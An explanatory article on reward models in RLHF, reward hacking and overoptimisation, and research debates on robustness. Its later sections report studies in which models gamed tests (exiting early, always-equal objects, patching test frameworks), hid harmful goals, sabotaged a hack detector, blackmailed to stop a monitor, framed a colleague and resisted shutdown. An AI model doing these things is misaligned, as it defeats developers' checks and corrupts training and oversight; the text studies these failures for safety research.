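# Robust reward models and safe reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

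## What is a reward model, and how does fine-tuning use it?

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers use it late in building a chatbot, for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of Atari play to InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed.

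The training algorithm uses only the reward model's scores and has no direct access to what people like, so it reinforces whatever scores highly, including outputs the reward model overrates by mistake. This is the basis for the claim that this kind of training is safe only if the reward model is robust, which roughly means that its scores stay reliable as training optimizes for them.

Developers train a language model in two stages before reinforcement learning begins. The first, pretraining on a huge body of text, teaches the model to continue a passage. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model. Prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to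 imitate good sample answers, so that it answers and then stops. The resulting model is the reference policy, the starting point for reinforcement learning.

### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a running example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

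Having people judge every answer the model writes during training is impractical, because a run can go through thousands of batches of answers, sometimes millions, and each batch needs scores before the next update. Human labels have been too expensive even for studying the process, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Lambert puts data budgets for RLHF at $100,000 to $1 million, more than most open research groups could afford. Developers therefore buy a limited number of human judgements (InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts) and train a reward model to predict the rest.

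Developers ask raters for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Ranking several answers also produces many comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. Where the old layer predicted the next word, the new one takes the model's internal summary of the text (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) and turns it into a single score. To fit that score to the raters' choices, developers need a rule linking the two, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

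$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and the formula turns it into a 73% chance that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made: −ln 0.73, or 0.31. Had the rater picked Zuma, the loss would have been −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training would have pulled the two scores hard in the other direction.

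The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so training doesn't determine their absolute values. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% probability and the same loss as any other pair one point apart. Because raters compare answers to the same question, a different constant can be added to the scores for each question without changing the loss. A score of 2.0 for an answer about South African politics and a score of 2.0 for a recipe therefore need not mean equal quality.

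The loss also has no term for an answer that nobody compared. A third reply to the South African question might name the right president and then add four paragraphs of confident fabrication about him. If no rater saw anything like it, its score depends on how the network generalises from the pairs it was trained on. That score may be appropriate, but the loss doesn't guarantee it, and a low loss on the recorded pairs isn't evidence either way.

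### One step of reinforcement learning

The language model in training is called the policy, because researchers treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a single training step as sampling responses from the policy, scoring each one, and adjusting the parameters so that higher-scoring responses become more probable. To make the adjustment, the algorithm computes the parameter change that would make a given response more likely and multiplies it by the response's advantage, which measures how much better the response did than some baseline. The response becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward is usually one number for the whole response, with no indication of which sentences contributed to it.

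Algorithms differ mostly in where the baseline comes from and how they keep the steps small. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect from each point in the answer onwards. It also caps the updates by no longer pushing a word's probability once it has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction since the answers were sampled. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps the cap but drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to the South African question score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0 and the advantages are about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. GRPO therefore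 pushes the first answer's probability up and the last two answers' probabilities down, and does not push the second either way. Subtracting the mean also cancels the free constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves open, so the constant does not affect GRPO.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without any reinforcement learning. It draws n responses from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This too shifts the distribution of answers that a user sees, and the shift has a known size. The usual measure is KL divergence: take the responses that the new policy produces, ask how many times more probable each one is than under the reference policy, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. For best-of-n the divergence is

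$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats (the unit for natural logarithms), provided ties and repeated answers are rare enough to ignore. For n = 4 that is 0.64, for n = 16 it is 1.8, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.9, which means that a typical winner is several hundred times more probable under the procedure than it was before. Growth is slow from there. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning spent far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in their experiments, and they warn against using the figure to compare how hard two different methods have optimised.

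### The penalty for moving away

Left to maximise the score alone, the policy may drift a long way from the reference policy and exploit weaknesses of the reward model, as Liu and colleagues put it. The common countermeasure is to charge for the drift. In place of the plain reward, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

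where x is the prompt, y a response, π the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and β a number that the developer chooses. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute the formula back into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. In words: take each response's old probability, multiply it by the exponential of its score over β, and rescale.

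Suppose the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer and the Zuma answer equally often, and their scores are again 2.0 and 1.0. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.7 times as often as the Zuma answer. At β = 0.1, it gives it about 22,000 times as often. The same exponential amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reference policy writes some bad answer once in a million tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it two points above all other answers, which score the same. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the bad answer more than 99% of the time. A high enough score can make any response likely unless the reference policy gives it zero probability, and language models give almost nothing a probability of exactly zero.

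Actual training runs stop well short of this optimum, so the example overstates what happens in practice. It does show that training pushes the model towards exploiting the reward model's errors, and that the penalty reduces this effect without eliminating it. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common as training has shifted towards answers a program can check, and that many projects of this kind switch it off.

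### From what people want to what the model gets

The score is three steps removed from what somebody wants, which in this case is the name of the current South African president and perhaps a warning if the name may be out of date. A rater, who may not know the answer either, judges how two pieces of text look. The rater's recorded choice becomes the label. The score is the reward model's prediction of such labels for answers that nobody has labelled.

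Errors can enter at each step. A rater can prefer the fluent answer to the correct one. Raters also disagree with each other, and Liu and colleagues describe the feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. The label leaves out most of what the rater thought. In the PRISM pair, it records that the rater preferred the second answer, but not whether the reason was the correct name, the advice to check, or the greater length. The label usually omits the strength of the preference too. Meta tried to capture that strength in Llama 2 by adding a term to the loss, then removed the term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. If the better answer is also the longer one in many pairs, the reward model may learn to reward length.

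The true reward is the quality at the start of the chain, and the proxy reward is the score at the end. A reward model that predicted every label perfectly would still contain the errors from earlier steps, so accuracy against human labels is at most part of robustness.

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without the quality the reward is meant to measure. For example, a policy might pad every answer because the reward model overrates length. This requires no intention to deceive.

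Gao and colleagues state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model is a measure while it ranks answers written without regard to it, but it becomes a target once training selects answers for their scores. Past some point, increasing the proxy reward can reduce the true reward. Researchers have measured this effect, which they call overoptimisation.

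### Other sources of reward

For some tasks, a verifier can supply the reward instead of a learned reward model. The simplest verifiers are programs that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a piece of code against its tests. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that the main advantage of verifiers is a clear pass or fail that does not depend on costly and noisy human judgement. They also note that verifiers typically need problems with a known answer or specification, and that many give feedback only at the end of a long solution, without showing where it went wrong.

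The AI judge, a general language model prompted to grade responses, often with a rubric, falls between the two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a scheme in which the judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and each criterion has a positive or negative weight. The reward is the sum of the weights that apply divided by the total of the positive ones. A rubric for the South African question might give 5 for the right name, 2 for advising the user to check, and −3 for padding. An answer with the right name, no advice and a lot of padding would then earn (5 − 3)/7, or about 0.29. Both substitutes can also fail, in different ways from a reward model.

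Much of the field now uses verifiers instead of learned reward models. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes verifiers as the dominant approach for models trained to reason at length, with GRPO as the default algorithm. The developers of Mellum2, a language model released in 2026, used only program checks in their reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so they did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". That is a good reason to avoid reward models where such checks exist, but many qualities are hard to check this way. A program can test whether an answer contains the name Cyril Ramaphosa, but it can hardly judge whether the advice that follows is useful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book for practitioners, urges readers to make tasks verifiable whenever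 they can, but says that open-ended helpfulness is mostly not verifiable and leaves it to learned reward models.

For this reason, developers often combine verifiers with reward models. DeepSeek's R1, the 2025 model that popularised training on checkable answers, finished with a stage that used verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which aims at the same penalised objective but fits the policy directly to the recorded comparisons. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook still lists preference tuning as one of the three main methods of training after pretraining, along with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Lambert also notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders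 cannot tell how much of it still relies on learned scores.

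## Why might safe fine-tuning need a robust reward model?

The argument has five steps:

1. Reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.
2. Every reward model has errors, and some of them give bad responses high scores.
3. The training objective therefore favours those bad responses along with the good ones.
4. A policy that training has rewarded for bad responses can end up misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways, or pursues ends, that its developers don't want.
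5. So the training is safe only if the reward model can withstand the policy, with scores that stay reliable on whatever the policy comes to produce.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, because they only restate how the algorithm works and add that reward models are imperfect. The other two are open to challenge. Undeserved reward might do little lasting damage, and something other than a robust reward model, such as a steady supply of new human labels, might catch the errors in time.

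A reward model's robustness is a matter of degree. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), the only known reliable way to measure it is to train a policy against the reward model and see how long reward hacking takes to appear. A reward model that resists hacking in a short training run may fail in a longer one, so "robust" here means robust against a given amount of training of a given policy.

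### Main systems and helpers

In the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and colleagues (2023) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, made the argument for a much wider class of methods than RLHF. They start from the fact that most plans for making an AI system safe rely on other AI systems. The main system will act in the world, for instance by talking to users, and the other systems, the helpers, train or check it. In RLHF, the policy is the main system and the reward model is a helper.

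Such a plan fails if the main system can get a helper's approval for behaviour that doesn't deserve it. Gleave and colleagues expect that it usually can, because they know of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that has withstood a well-resourced attack. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score, may amount to such an attack even if nobody plans one.

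They judge the danger for each method by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Its ability depends on its computing resources and on how much information it has about the helper, from a rough idea of the design to full access to the parameters. Its incentive is strong when training maximises the helper's output. They call the resulting ratings subjective, and the ratings are not based on experiments.

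| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI assistance for people judging work too hard to judge alone) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (copying demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (copying a model that consults copies of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
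| Auditing tools (tests and inspection that supply no training signal) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Incentive seems to matter more than ability in these ratings. In the amplification scheme, a model answers a hard question by putting smaller questions to copies of itself. This makes it unusually well placed to find its own weak points, and Gleave and colleagues rate its ability high. But it gains nothing from a question that makes it fail, and they rate the risk lower than for RLHF, where the ability is only medium. Imitation seems safer still, because the model is trained only to match a set of examples. However, imitation is limited to roughly human performance, so developers who want more need another training signal.

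The evidence that helper models have easily found flaws comes mostly from other fields, in particular from image classifiers and a superhuman Go program that a much weaker opponent learned to beat. But Gleave and colleagues give one example from language models. Even when developers retrained reward models on new human feedback during fine-tuning, the reward models still gave high scores to gibberish, so the developers needed a KL penalty to keep the policy from producing it.

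### Odds on a solution

Gleave and colleagues also estimated when, if ever, researchers will solve adversarial robustness. They count the problem as solved once nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could still trick a system into giving up an extra 10% in a trade. In March 2023, they judged the chance of a solution to be 20% before transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake the economy) and 45% after it, with a 35% chance that the problem is never solved.

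They based the 20% on the chance of a breakthrough, or of steady gains as models improve. For the 45%, they reasoned that people would spend far more on the problem if the world economy ran on vulnerable AI, and that AI systems could do part of the research. They drew a comparison with cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades until codemakers developed ciphers that no one has yet broken. The 35% reflects the possibility that attacks and defences will keep improving together. Humans don't rule this out, because they can be manipulated too, as when cults persuade some members to give up their savings.

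The figures add up to an 80% chance that the helpers used to train the first transformative system will be exploitable. This estimate applies only loosely to reward models, because it covers AI systems of every kind and attackers with serious resources. A reward model might withstand its own policy for the length of a training run even if a determined human could easily exploit it. Gleave left the question open in a talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*. He counted some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples without a solution, but added that more computing power and data had solved other problems after a decade of failed attempts.

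Gleave and colleagues, who made the case at greatest length, think that safe training needs either a robust helper or a method that works even when the helper is vulnerable. This matters for the fifth step of the argument because it means that a robust helper is not the only option. They prefer the second option because years of work on robustness had brought only modest progress, so they do not conclude that developers should put their effort into robust reward models.

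### The reply from repeated feedback

In the discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that RLHF was already such a method, and Gleave replied to him.

Suppose the reward model overrates the South African reply with the four fabricated paragraphs, so that training makes such replies more common. If developers keep collecting human comparisons on the policy's latest outputs, the fabrications appear in the next batch, raters mark them down, and retraining the reward model lowers their scores. The reward model still has other flaws, but they do no harm until the policy produces outputs that trigger them, and the next round of labels can then correct them.

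Greenblatt thinks a reward model only needs to be right, on average, about what the current policy writes, rather than reliable on every possible input. This is called local robustness. Each round of labels allows a little more optimisation before the scores become unreliable. A fragile reward model makes this process more expensive because developers must buy labels more often, a problem researchers call poor sample efficiency. Greenblatt saw no sign of this becoming a serious obstacle. RLHF was commercially popular, and as he understood it, larger models needed fewer labels to learn the same thing.

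Human raters must still be robust to the policy. If they find the fabricated paragraphs convincing, each new batch of labels confirms the reward model's mistake. Greenblatt accepted this requirement, but he regarded it as a quite different problem from making a network robust.

Gleave conceded that for ordinary RLHF with repeated feedback, the problem was mostly sample efficiency, and that a process that failed to converge would probably produce a useless policy before a dangerous one. But he disagreed about how bad the inefficiency could get.

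One of Gleave's worries was that a policy might find and exploit a flaw faster than people can label the results, especially when reinforcement learning has to teach an ability that pretraining did not supply. Teaching a new ability takes many more training steps than bringing out an existing one. Fresh labels for every stage then cost too much, so developers rely on the reward model for longer between corrections. Greenblatt answered that developers already collect labels during training to prevent this. Gleave agreed, but thought they did as little of it as possible because it is a nuisance.

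Gleave also feared that the number of labels needed could grow exponentially instead of linearly. Suppose that twenty bad habits, such as padding, flattery and invented citations, each raise the score. If corrections generalise, so that marking down flattery in a few answers lowers its score everywhere, the labels needed grow in proportion to the number of habits. But if every combination of habits raises the score in a different way and needs its own correction, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, to correct. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts. Gleave remarked that developers might then as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy's outputs directly. He offered this as a possibility and did not estimate its likelihood. He argued that researchers who deliberately search for a model's flaws and train on them still end up with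 vulnerable models, and he saw no reason why RLHF, which does the same thing by accident, should do better.

That last point doesn't quite answer Greenblatt, who never claimed that the reward model would become robust in general. Gleave's remaining reply does address his claim, accepting that robustness near the current policy would be enough but saying that the reward models of 2023 weren't robust even there. He gave no figures to support this, and the gibberish example shows a failure without showing how common such failures were.

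Both men were arguing about how many human labels it takes to keep a reward model accurate as the policy improves and the tasks get harder, but neither had measured this. Gleave had a point that the public record is a poor guide to the number, since people hear about the tasks on which RLHF worked. He also suggested changing the method to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each correction, so that it never keeps what it learned from a wrong reward.

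The reply is weakest where people can't judge the output. If a policy writes a long proof or a large program that no rater can follow, the next batch of labels contains no correction. Greenblatt thought his reasoning extended to scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge such work. Gleave doubted it, because the people relying on the assisting system might not notice a flaw in it.

### Three ways for the method to fail

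In the same discussion, Gleave divided the possible failures of RLHF into three kinds: raters may reward the wrong thing, the reward model may mispredict the raters' judgments, or training may produce a capable policy that pursues something other than what the reward model scores.

A robust reward model directly prevents only errors in predicting raters' judgments. It would not have helped in one case that Gleave and colleagues mention, where a robot trained on human feedback learned to look as though it were grasping an object without doing so. The robot fooled its raters, so a reward model that matched their judgments perfectly would still have given the robot full reward.

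A policy with aims of its own could behave well throughout training and deserve every reward it gets, leaving no wrong scores for a more robust reward model to correct. Robustness might still help indirectly, by making longer training possible. Gleave imagined a model that is already misaligned after pretraining. A little reinforcement learning would not change its aims, but a lot of it with accurate rewards might. Training that long on a flawed reward model would lead to reward hacking. He found this scenario frightening even with robustness solved, and he expected robustness to make more difference when the starting model is harmless and developers want to push it well beyond human performance.

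Greenblatt challenged the fourth step, doubting that misprediction was dangerous. He argued that a policy that has learned to score well on a faulty reward model is a worse product, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the fault, which shows up early because a policy doesn't need much intelligence to stumble into it. Gleave answered that a wrong reward might have lasting effects. If training once rewards bad behaviour, it may strengthen a part of the network that works against the developers' interests, and he was unsure whether later corrections would remove that part or teach it to avoid detection. Both positions were speculative in 2023, but experiments on the wider behaviour of reward-hacking models can help to answer the question.

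Gleave and Greenblatt also used "reward hacking" differently. Gleave meant exploiting a reward model's mispredictions, while Greenblatt usually meant fooling the people who give the feedback. A reward model that predicts the raters more accurately fixes only the problem Gleave described.

### When a wrong reward is tolerable

Much of this disagreement depends on how much harm a single bad output can do. In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that all that counts is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. One condition is that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources away from people.

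He gives the idea a mathematical form. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes, ρ the most that any one decision can cost, and k the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a fully aligned system, to be at most of the order of

$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

The goal is attractive because the permitted total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. When that number rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the permitted total grows tenfold, so the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. The system behaves badly for a while whenever its inputs change, then adapts, and the losses from these periods become small relative to everything it does. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the whole amount at stake, and the bound allows all of it to be lost.

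Learning theory gives a guarantee of this form for simple problems in which the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley and descent leads to the bottom. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them and says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. His derivation also assumes a perfect objective, one that measures exactly how good each decision was. It therefore supports Greenblatt's claim that retraining can handle distribution shift, but it doesn't address the problem of raters who misjudge what they see. Christiano considers finding a good enough objective the main remaining difficulty.

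When the stakes are low, an occasional wrong reward is tolerable if people notice the result and retrain the model before the damage adds up, as with a chatbot that pads its answers for a month. But if a model has permission to delete a company's records, one wrongly rewarded habit could do more damage than any later correction could repair.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward model assigns +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing and, because of a flaw, +3 for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. The car is open to attack, but the worst an attacker can do is waste the passenger's time. If the flaw had given +3 for crashing instead, the reward model would still contain only one error, but the car would be lethal. A developer might therefore get by with a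 reward model that often misjudges style, as long as it is reliable about catastrophes.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety, though. Christiano describes a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, conditions could get steadily worse even if no single decision mattered much. Retraining doesn't prevent this, because nobody recognises the individual steps as mistakes.

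Greenblatt said that he had been assuming low stakes throughout. For high stakes, he thought a reward model that was always correct would be enough, because developers could use it as a filter to block bad actions before they took effect. Strictly, the model would only need to avoid ever giving a very bad output a decent score. He added that developers would also have to rule out collusion between the policy and the filter, and physical seizure of the channel that carries the reward. He therefore saw a use for extreme robustness in a model that guards deployed systems, but thought it unnecessary for the reward model in an ordinary fine-tuning run. An overrated chat answer usually harms nobody during training because nobody acts on it, but this no longer holds once the policy trains with tools that reach real systems.

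### Does the policy want the reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to this way of thinking before FAR.AI's essay appeared. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that people confuse what reward does with what a trained system wants. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A system trained to put away rubbish may come to care about tidy rooms, about picking things up, or about nothing in particular. It need not care about the reward, just as people don't care only about the chemical signals that shaped their habits.

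*Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022) applies this to design. If developers build an agent whose goal is a high rating from some grader, the agent has a reason to look for anything the grader overrates. A more capable agent will find more of these errors, so the developers need a grader with no exploitable flaws. Turner thinks this need comes from a mistake in the design, and that developers should instead build an agent that cares about the task itself. An agent that cares about tidy rooms, for example, has no use for a trick that makes an inspector think a dirty room is clean.

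This is a persuasive point about motives, and it counts against saying that a policy is "trying" to fool its reward model. It weakens the five-step argument less, because the third step is about the training objective, not what the policy wants. Suppose a policy that isn't trying to score highly happens to write the fabricated reply once in a group of four. The reward model gives it 3.0, against 2.0 for the good Ramaphosa answer and 1.0 for each of two Zuma answers. GRPO calculates advantages of about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9 from these rewards alone, so the fabrication's advantage is five times the good answer's regardless of why the policy wrote it.

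Turner's distinction affects how robust the reward model has to be. Training can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. A policy that isn't seeking a high score finds the reward model's flaws by chance, starting with the common ones, and may never produce the bizarre text needed to trigger a rare one. A policy that understands how its training works and seeks a high score could search for the rare flaws too. Local robustness may therefore be enough if developers succeed in building the kind of agent Turner recommends, but an agent that seeks high ratings requires something closer to worst-case robustness.

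His recommendation also has to work at least partly through the training signal. Fine-tuning meant to make a policy care about accuracy will do the opposite if the reward model regularly scores confident fabrications higher than plain correct answers. Rare scoring errors need not matter, since people acquire decent values even from upbringings full of misplaced praise, but a consistent error on the kind of answer the policy routinely writes would.

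## Does a hacked reward make a model dangerous or only less useful?

Greenblatt argued that exploiting a reward does nothing worse than waste training. That claim fails if training on a flawed reward also makes a model behave harmfully in other situations, where cheating earns nothing.

Researchers had reason to expect that reward hacking could lead to other bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They used the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. But it was unclear whether reward hacking would have the same effect, because gaming a test often harms nobody, while insecure code harms the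 person who asked for it.

### Anthropic's coding experiment

The main evidence that a hacked reward can make a model dangerous came from Anthropic in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues first made sure that a pretrained model knew three ways to cheat: ending the program before any test could fail, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, and altering the test framework so that every test passes. One version of the model learned these tricks from synthetic documents, which are invented articles and posts that describe them. Another read about them in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a task.

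The researchers then chose coding environments from Anthropic's production training where these tricks could work, and ran reinforcement learning on them. Test programs, not a learned reward model, supplied the reward for the coding tasks.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, its scores rose sharply on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, which the training had never rewarded. In half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly reply. When the researchers had it work on their own research code, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. It also cooperated with malicious outsiders.

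Ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chat-style prompts, made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted with tools. Preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable all worked better. With the last method, called inoculation prompting, the model hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

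This result is strong evidence against the claim that hacking is always benign. It is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose environments where the hacks would earn reward.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues had reported something similar a few months earlier in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They wrote more than a thousand conversations in which a user sets a small task, such as a poem or a simple function, and explains how the answer will be graded. The assistant games the grading method instead of doing the task well. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two sizes of Qwen3 to imitate these answers.

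The trained models gamed new tasks too. They chose less knowledgeable graders when they had a choice, and when asked to write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave themselves the maximum. GPT-4.1 went further. It wrote fantasies about a dictatorship, advised a user to poison her husband, and tried to avoid being shut down. The hacks in the training data were harmless, so the harmful content must have come from somewhere else in the model. But these models were imitating cheating that somebody else had written. Anthropic's experiment rewarded a policy for its own cheating, so it better tests what a bad reward does.

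### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiment exactly because its model and environments aren't public. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and public programming problems. In one version, they described the hacks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. In another, they taught the models the hacks through about 70,000 synthetic documents. They then ran Anthropic's six misalignment tests with a stricter judge, because the original grading had counted gibberish and confusion in smaller models as misalignment.

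Most of the models learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The table gives the rates for several of the hacking runs. In the monitor test, the model can use blackmail to stop the installation of a system for detecting misaligned AI. In the colleague test, it can fabricate a violation by a human portfolio manager, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role.

| Model | How it learned of the hacks | Average over six tests | Disrupts the monitor | Frames a colleague |
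|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of each average comes from one or two tests. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the 65% rate of framing a colleague accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. GPT-OSS 120B showed little increase after learning to hack from the prompt, and its average went down when Golechha and colleagues combined the prompt with the documents. But fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, the original method for producing emergent misalignment, also raised the average by only about 4 points. Open models of this size may show less of the effect,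 whatever causes it.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect so that honest solutions would fail. After only 24 training steps, the models that had discovered the hacks used them almost every time. Their misalignment rose as the hacking began. It did not rise in runs that never learned to hack, or in models trained on a version with the loopholes closed. The researchers repeated each condition four or five times, so a single unlucky run can't explain the difference, but they tested only one model in one environment.

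Learning to hack rewards doesn't always make a model misaligned more broadly. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat on a varied set of hackable coding tasks without being told about the hacks. They also cheated in unfamiliar environments, but showed almost no misalignment on Anthropic's tests, apart from the monitor test, which Kimi sometimes failed even before training. GPT-OSS also cheated when it was strongly forbidden to, and its behaviour elsewhere was no different.

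Possible reasons for the disagreement include the choice of model, earlier safety training, the variety of the hacks and whether the model had already been trained on text about hacking. Each study changed more than one of these factors. The positive results show that a hacked reward can do wider damage, but not that hacking regularly produces a dangerous model.

### Why cheating might spread

The usual explanation is that rewarding a hack can change the model's character. Pretraining data includes a great deal of text about people who cheat, and much of it associates cheating with dishonesty and ill will. When reinforcement learning rewards a hack, the policy can become more likely to repeat it either by learning that particular trick or by shifting towards the kind of character who would use such tricks. The shift in character raises the reward on many coding problems at once, but it also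 affects what the model does when somebody asks about its goals or offers it a chance to frame a colleague.

Inoculation prompting is evidence for this account. Jose and Stastny told some models in the training prompt that passing the tests was the only goal and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models hacked, but they scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked. The reward was the same with and without this prompt, so the harm seems to depend on what the hack implies about the character who performs it.

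To test the role of association directly, they also wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't already have. After training on these documents and then learning to hack, the model gave consequence-based answers to moral questions much more often. Neither the documents nor learning to hack had this effect alone. Training a model on one trait can therefore also produce another that the model associates with it.

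Breaking an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment was harder. The same researchers wrote 56,000 documents presenting hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. A model trained on them described hacking favourably and defended that view when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than hacking models that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment while changing only what the model said about it. A developer who checked the model's stated opinions before it learned to hack would have expected it to become less misaligned.

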